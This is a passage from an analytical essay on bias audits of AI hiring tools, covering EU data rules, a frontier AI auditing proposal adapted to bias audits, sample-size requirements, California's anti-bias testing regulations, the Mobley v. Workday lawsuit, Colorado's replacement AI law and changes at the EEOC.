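There are some outside checks. A bank must study the effects on people's fundamental rights before it uses AI to assess creditworthiness, but a private employer using a hiring tool does not have to. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request a provider's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. A provider that considers its system too harmless to count as high-risk must document its reasons and register the system, neither of which New York requires.

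The amendment makes it easier for companies to test for bias but may make it harder for outsiders to check the tests. Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to find and correct bias when no other data would do. This solves a problem familiar to New York's auditors and American lenders, who often lack such data. But other parties are not allowed to access the data, and the company must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

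Read literally, these conditions would prevent an auditor from copying the records and a second auditor from repeating the test later. The auditor might be able to send code for the company to run and get back only the totals for each group. That would protect applicants' privacy, but the auditor would have to trust that the company ran the code on complete records. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this legal sense, so audits of those characteristics would be easier to check than audits of ethnicity.

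### What a bias audit could borrow from frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent plan for AI audits, proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Discrimination is not one of these four categories, but the plan addresses how sure an auditor is and what keeps the auditor independent, two questions that most of the documents above neglect.

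The plan has four levels of assurance. The last column of the table adapts the plan to hiring tools and is not part of the plan itself.

| Level | What the frontier auditor does | What a bias auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Spends weeks or a few months testing one system, with some confidential information | Recalculate impact ratios from the company's records and run paired tests on the product |
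| 2, moderate | Spends months or longer, interviews staff, reads internal records and repeats some of the company's tests | Draw a fresh sample of records, repeat the company's bias test, interview recruiters and confirm that employers use the version tested |
| 3, high | Works with the company for years, with full access to its models and freedom to examine any concern | Follow selection rates continuously and investigate any job or cut-off |
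| 4, very high | Verifies continuously, in a way designed to detect deliberate deception | Rule out that the company removed or altered records |

Brundage and colleagues regarded the first level as the best of current practice. They thought the second could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment, but they did not think the top two were feasible yet.

Readers can learn little about an audit's place on the scale from the phrase "reasonable assurance." BABL AI used it for HackerRank's plagiarism detector without running any tests of its own, and that audit would probably fall short of level 1. The Northeastern team's audit is harder to place because the team read pymetrics' source code, which goes beyond level 2, but assumed that the company was acting in good faith. An auditor's access, the length of the work and the auditor's trust in the company do not always increase together, so a bias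 audit could report the three separately.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties. They also propose standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between an audit firm and a company it audits. They want auditors to choose their own measures, whereas Lam and colleagues prefer that auditors check the company's own test. Auditors who choose their own measures would be better at catching a flattering definition of success, such as HackerRank's, which included everyone it did not flag.

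The plan warns against what it calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor wrongly extends a sound finding about one part to the whole. A company might offer its least problematic product for audit, or change its settings afterwards. HireVue's audit covered one use of one product, and an employer can change a cut-off in seconds. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings come with explicit conditions and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An auditor might state, for instance, that a result applies only to version 3.2 of a tool, for warehouse jobs, at cut-offs between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

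They also suggest that funders pay for public reviews of finished audits, and that a body like the PCAOB, which inspects US financial auditors, supervise algorithmic auditors. Gerchick and colleagues' study of New York's audits was in effect a public review of this kind, and it found problems that any individual reader would probably have missed.

The plan is a proposal, and there is little evidence yet about how it would work. Some of the contributors come from organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Not all of the contributors endorse every claim. Frontier auditing also concerns a handful of very rich companies, whereas thousands of employers use hiring tools, and many could not pay for months of work. Regulators could require level 2 only from vendors whose tools screen very large numbers of people, and let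 employers who use those tools rely on the result for everything except their own cut-offs and records.

### The case for fixing standards now

The strongest reason to set standards soon is that companies and auditors already make these choices separately for each contract. PolicyLink wrote its standards because it saw "considerable variance" in how auditors worked and what they reported. The EU worries that, without standards, its member states will interpret the same duties differently. A company that can choose among methods will tend to choose one that makes its product look good, and someone reading the audit cannot easily tell whether it did.

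Some requirements also need no agreement about fairness. Whatever measure an auditor uses, the report can give the tool's version, the count in each group and the margin of error. A standard can even deal with sample size if it sets a rule instead of a number. Suppose it requires an 80% chance of detecting an impact ratio of 0.8, counting a gap as detected at about two standard errors. If the tool advances a share $p_1$ of one group and $p_2$ of the other, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

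$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 comes from $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where 1.96 is the more exact form of "two standard errors" and 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%.

| Selection rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | about 385 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 |
| 1% and 0.8% | about 35,000 |

The rule works both for a tool that advances half its applicants and for one that advances 1%, whereas a fixed minimum of 400 people would suit the first but be nearly useless for the second. For groups that are too small, Ferrara proposes replacing the usual test with Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible values for the disparity. With few people, the range is wide. A standard could specify when auditors should switch between the two methods.

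The main objection is that few employers have 3,200 applicants from each group for one job, so many auditors would have to conclude that they have too little data to answer the question. But that conclusion would at least give employers a reason to pool their data or commission a paired test.

### The case for waiting

A standard can keep a poor method in use, as regulators' tolerance of drop-one analysis did in lending. Researchers still don't know why different tests of language models give different results, and a standard prompt chosen in 2024 might have missed a gap between groups. In 2022 Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that would have to comply, told Congress that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's.

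Haste can also damage the process. *Standardised bias?* questions whether technical committees have the legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. The European committee's ongoing work is confidential, so outsiders depend heavily on the public consultation. If a successful consultation can replace the final vote, outsiders lose one chance to see how the committee responded to their comments.

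These arguments are strongest against a fixed threshold or a single compulsory test, and much weaker against requirements to publish counts, versions and margins of error, because better methods would need the same information. Waiting for better methods can also delay regulation. The EU postponed its duties for hiring and lending tools by 16 months, and gave late standards as one of its main reasons. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of a bad standard by making it expire unless someone shows that it still works.

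### The case against relying on audits

The AI Now Institute doubts that better standards would solve the problem. It objects that audits only require a company to inspect and document its system, whereas a firm rule would forbid certain uses. Large companies can treat the paperwork as a routine business expense, and several, including Microsoft and Google, have published audit tools or templates. AI Now considers bias testing both the most mature part of this field and the most obviously deficient, because testers usually study a model apart from the people who use it. Involving the communities that AI harms is a popular remedy, but it gives more work to the people with the fewest resources.

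AI Now also warns that audits distract from a more basic question, which it quotes from Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" An auditor hired only to compare selection rates has no reason to consider that question.

A ban on discrimination needs evidence too, because a regulator cannot enforce it without finding out how a system treats people. Group comparisons are among the few ways to do that. AI Now itself credits uninvited audits by journalists and academics with drawing public attention to harms from AI. It also speaks well of inspections in which a regulator had a narrow question, such as the Australian competition authority's investigation of the travel site Trivago's algorithms. These inspections checked a company against a clear standard of harm, and the regulator could also consider executives' testimony. These examples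 are a stronger argument for giving more precise standards to regulators with legal powers than against auditing.

A better audit would help less with the question about justice. A hiring tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would do very well in a comparison of selection rates, but an employer would have no good reason to use it, and rejected applicants could justifiably object.

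## California, where anti-bias testing is evidence

New York City prescribes a calculation for hiring audits, and standards bodies describe how to look for bias, but neither has settled how good an audit must be. California leaves that to the courts, case by case. Its employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since 1 October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence when someone sues for discrimination. They set no audit method, timetable or pass mark.

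California's Civil Rights Council writes the rules under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents the rules as clarifying how existing law applies to new technology.

### What the regulations provide

The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) bars employers from using an automated system that discriminates on a protected basis, subject to any available defence. Both sides may rely on "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" or of comparable steps to prevent discrimination, including the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the effort, its results, and the response to them. The text is dated four days before the council's vote, but Data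 Protection Report (2025) quotes the same wording from the approved version.

The regulations cover any computational process that makes, or helps a person make, a decision about hiring, pay or another employment benefit. This is much broader than New York's test, so an employer that gives software exactly half the weight in a decision is subject to California's rules but not to Local Law 144.

Employers must also keep the system's data, including its inputs and outputs, for four years. They must separately record each applicant's race, sex and national origin. So even an employer that never tests its tool should have much of what a plaintiff's expert would need to test it.

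Lawyers disagree about whether the regulations require testing. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, of the law firm Littler, list anti-bias testing among the requirements, while the law firm Duane Morris advises that employers do not have to test. A third firm, Hinshaw & Culbertson, calls testing an affirmative defence, which normally means one that can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are right. The text supports Duane Morris, because no provision orders a test. A good test also doesn't defeat a claim by itself, so it isn't an affirmative defence in the usual sense. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* describes the practical effect better, since an employer may skip the test but the applicant's lawyer may then point that out to a jury.

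According to the California Civil Rights Council's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the first draft of the rules made testing relevant only to the employer's defence, and the only factors it listed were the testing's quality, recency and scope. The final text also lets applicants use a lack of testing against the employer. It adds efficacy, results and the employer's response to those results as factors, so an employer should gain less from a quick test whose results it ignored.

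The March 2025 text drops a separate record-keeping duty for vendors. The draft would have required anyone who sold such a system to keep relevant records, including training data, for four years after its last use. The council had argued that employers often cannot see how a system works. It cited a Houston school district whose vendor treated its performance-scoring software as a trade secret and would not let the district check it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reports that the council left the extent of developers' liability to the state Legislature. A vendor can still be liable as an employer's agent if it performs one of the employer's traditional functions, such as screening applicants.

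### What the text leaves open

The regulations don't define anti-bias testing or any of the six factors, and they don't rank the factors by importance. A court could read "quality" as how carefully the tester worked and "efficacy" as whether the test could find discrimination, or it could treat the two as the same thing. The regulations adopt the federal Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, for deciding whether a tool has an adverse impact, but they adopt no comparable standard for deciding how good a test of the tool was.

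In a lawsuit, a judge would decide which evidence and experts the jury may hear, and whether the dispute needs a trial. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, would then decide how much weight to give the testing. Each side would probably hire an expert, and they could defend different fairness measures. An expert might cite NIST's framework or the IEEE standard, but the regulations don't require a jury to follow either.

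This gives California some of the flexibility that the writers of the DNA standard wanted, and it involves an opponent who has a reason to look for the test's weaknesses. But it will produce a general standard slowly, if at all, because many cases settle, juries rarely explain their verdicts, and one jury's view of a test does not bind the next. For now, employers cannot learn from the regulations whether 200 applicants per group is enough.

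An applicant claiming disability discrimination does not need statistics. The regulations allow a claim that a test screened out one disabled person, so a table of impact ratios, which compare groups, would be a poor response.

### An illustration with an old audit and an age claim

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a vendor's tool to screen 600 applicants for one job, 400 of them under 40 and 200 aged 40 or over. The tool advances 120 of the younger applicants (30%) and 40 of the older ones (20%). The impact ratio is 0.67, and the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A rejected applicant aged 52 sues for age discrimination.

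The employer presents the vendor's bias audit, which was 14 months old when the tool rejected the applicant. The audit pools data on 50,000 applicants to 40 employers and reports impact ratios above 0.9 by race and by sex, but it does not cover age.

Every figure in that audit could be correct and the tool could still disadvantage older people. Here are the employer's own 600 applicants, half of them women:

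| | Under 40 | 40 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 60 of 200 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 300 |
| Women advanced | 60 of 200 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 300 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% | 26.7% |

The impact ratio by sex is a perfect 1.00, while the ratio by age is 0.67.

The audit's main weakness is therefore its scope. It has almost no efficacy for this claim, because a comparison by race and sex could not have revealed an age gap of any size. The favourable results might persuade a jury that the employer took discrimination seriously, but they are not evidence about age.

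Quality is more debatable. With 50,000 applicants, the audit's margins of error should be small for the larger groups. But only a few hundred of those applicants may have applied to this employer, and the rest applied for different jobs at companies with different cut-offs.

The audit's age would matter a lot if the vendor had since replaced its model, but little if the vendor could show that nothing had changed. California sets no expiry date for audits. It also doesn't specify whether to measure recency from the rejection or another date, or how much credit an employer deserves for a test it ran after the applicant complained.

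The employer had no low ratio to respond to, so the argument about its response would depend on whether anyone noticed that age was missing. An email asking the vendor for results by age would help the employer, while one showing that the employer decided not to ask would help the applicant.

I suspect a sensible jury would give this audit very little weight, but the employer could still win. Under the regulations, an adverse impact on people aged 40 or over creates a presumption of discrimination, but the two sides can then argue about whether the tool is job-related and whether fairer alternatives exist, much as they would under Title VII. A study of whether the tool predicts job performance would help this employer more than any bias audit.

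It may also have lacked the data to test for age. California requires employers to keep records of race, sex and national origin, but not age, and generally forbids them to ask applicants for a birth or graduation date. An exception allows employers to collect statistics on applicants, but the employer would have to decide to use the exception before it needed the figures.

### Mobley v. Workday

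Missing age data has become an issue in the best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said its software had rejected him 80 to 100 times, and Workday replied that the suit's claims were false, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The suit relies on federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination and on California law, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains.

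Workday sells software to employers and does not hire applicants itself, so the court first had to decide whether applicants could sue it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. But she held that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Judges take the allegations in a complaint as true at this stage, so Workday can still dispute them.

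In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 or over could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test for this a "low bar".

Workday then argued that federal age law does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had agreed, but the California district court hearing the case had rejected that view in 2017. Lin allowed the claims, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing sums up the March 2026 order on Workday's motion to dismiss as "not much, carry on" and warns against reading too much into it.

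The California claims also survived. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin found a sufficient link to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. According to ITPro, she kept a claim about stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in work history, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

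The applicants now want to sue as a class, and a hearing is due in March 2027, as Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday argues that:

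- Employers make the decisions, and each one chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them.
- There is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the collective at all.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the applicants obtained contains no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

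The last argument is weaker than it sounds. People join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts will be full of rejections whether or not the software is biased. It would be better to compare the gap between older and younger applicants where a feature was on with the gap where it was off, but nobody can calculate that without knowing applicants' ages. Workday's first argument is stronger. It resembles the objection to pooled audits in New York, since a single figure for hundreds of employers could hide large differences between them.

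As of early December 2026, the court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. On testing, the parties have so far argued mainly about what the applicants' expert could measure, rather than whether Workday's own tests were good enough. They also continue to dispute access to evidence. In August, CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) drew lessons for employers from a magistrate judge's ruling on discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant material. If the California claims reach trial, the court may have to decide what the state's six factors mean.

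### Why lawsuits encourage testing but not openness

An employer deciding whether to test has to consider how each outcome would look in court:

| What the employer did | How it could matter in court |
|---|---|
| Ran no test | In California, the applicant can point to the lack of one |
| Tested and found no gap | Helps the employer if the test covered the right tool, job and group |
| Found a gap and reduced it | Shows a response, but also suggests that earlier applicants faced the gap |
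| Found a gap and changed nothing | Shows that the employer knew |

An employer is usually in the worst position if it tests, finds a gap and keeps using the tool unchanged, so an employer that doubts it would change the tool has a reason not to test. California's rules weaken that reason by letting the applicant use the lack of testing as evidence. The duty to keep records also weakens it, because the applicant's expert may find the gap even if the employer never looked.

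There is some evidence for both incentives. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government advised employers to preserve their documentation "to show a good faith effort". But Cathy O'Neil lost auditing work because lawyers preferred not to know the results, and some employers in New York paid for audits and then refused to post them. In the lending interviews, lenders said that routine examinations influenced them more than lawsuits did, which suggests that lawsuits alone are a fairly weak motive. None of this shows whether California employers have tested more since October 2025, and employers may not follow their lawyers' advice.

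California doesn't require anyone to publish a test, so an employer can prepare a defence without telling applicants anything. The employer can also ask its lawyers to commission the test, in the hope of keeping a bad result confidential. It would normally have to give up that confidentiality to use the result in court, but it could see whether the result was good before deciding to do so.

A weak test helps such an employer. With 100 applicants in each group, as in the earlier example, an auditor will usually miss a real gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. A jury that hears only "no significant gap" may be impressed. Under the efficacy factor, the applicant's lawyer can respond by asking how large a gap the test could have found.

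### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was meant to make companies look for discrimination before anyone sued. It imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* notes that it would have required organisations using certain high-risk systems to manage risk. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

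Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the compulsory impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mostly notice, record-keeping and human review when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. The new law should apply from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

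Supporters of the change feared that the original law would overregulate AI. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own. The case for the original law is that an assessment can catch a problem before a tool rejects thousands of people, whereas a lawsuit comes years later.

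The new law should help with a problem New York never solved, because applicants who receive a notice will at least know about the tool. Human review is less useful for finding disparate impact. A reviewer may correct a mistake in one rejected application, but can't tell from that application whether the tool rejects older people more often.

### The federal retreat in employment

Federal agencies have meanwhile moved away from group comparisons in both employment and lending. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley, although it had not brought an AI hiring case of its own. Its priorities changed after an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. In a letter to the agency's chair, Representative Bobby Scott cited a September 2025 report that the EEOC would close workers' disparate-impact complaints.

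In July 2026 the agency withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to the National Law Review. Later that month it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. The majority argued that the reports may be unconstitutional, that the agency can enforce the law without them, and that they burden employers, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. The law firm Seyfarth reports that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that investigators and employers need such data to analyze disparate impact and to study whether a test is valid.

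Kotagal is right that nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to them. The majority is also right to worry that an employer that watches these figures closely may start choosing people by race to improve them. In any case, the workforce reports are of limited use to auditors because they count the people a company employs, not those its software rejected.

The change affects who brings cases more than what the law forbids, since applicants can still sue over disparate impact. Littler notes that Colorado will require employers to report the same workforce data to the state from July 2027, even if the federal requirement ends. California lets large employers submit the federal reports instead of a state form, so if the federal requirement ends, those employers would presumably have to go back to the state form.

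California's regulations adopt the Uniform Guidelines by name, so the EEOC's plan to rescind its part of them creates uncertainty in the state. The regulations cite the 1978 version, so the four-fifths rule would probably remain state law, but an employer with a ratio below four-fifths would have good reason to argue that it no longer applies.

A national employer therefore has to satisfy a California jury that it acted on a bad result from a bias test, without giving federal officials grounds to say that it acted on the basis of race. Testing a hiring tool before using it can help. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding exam results after firefighters had earned them, but it left employers more room to consider fairness while designing a selection test. An employer that tests a tool early can drop a feature that does not predict job performance before the tool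 has scored any applicants.
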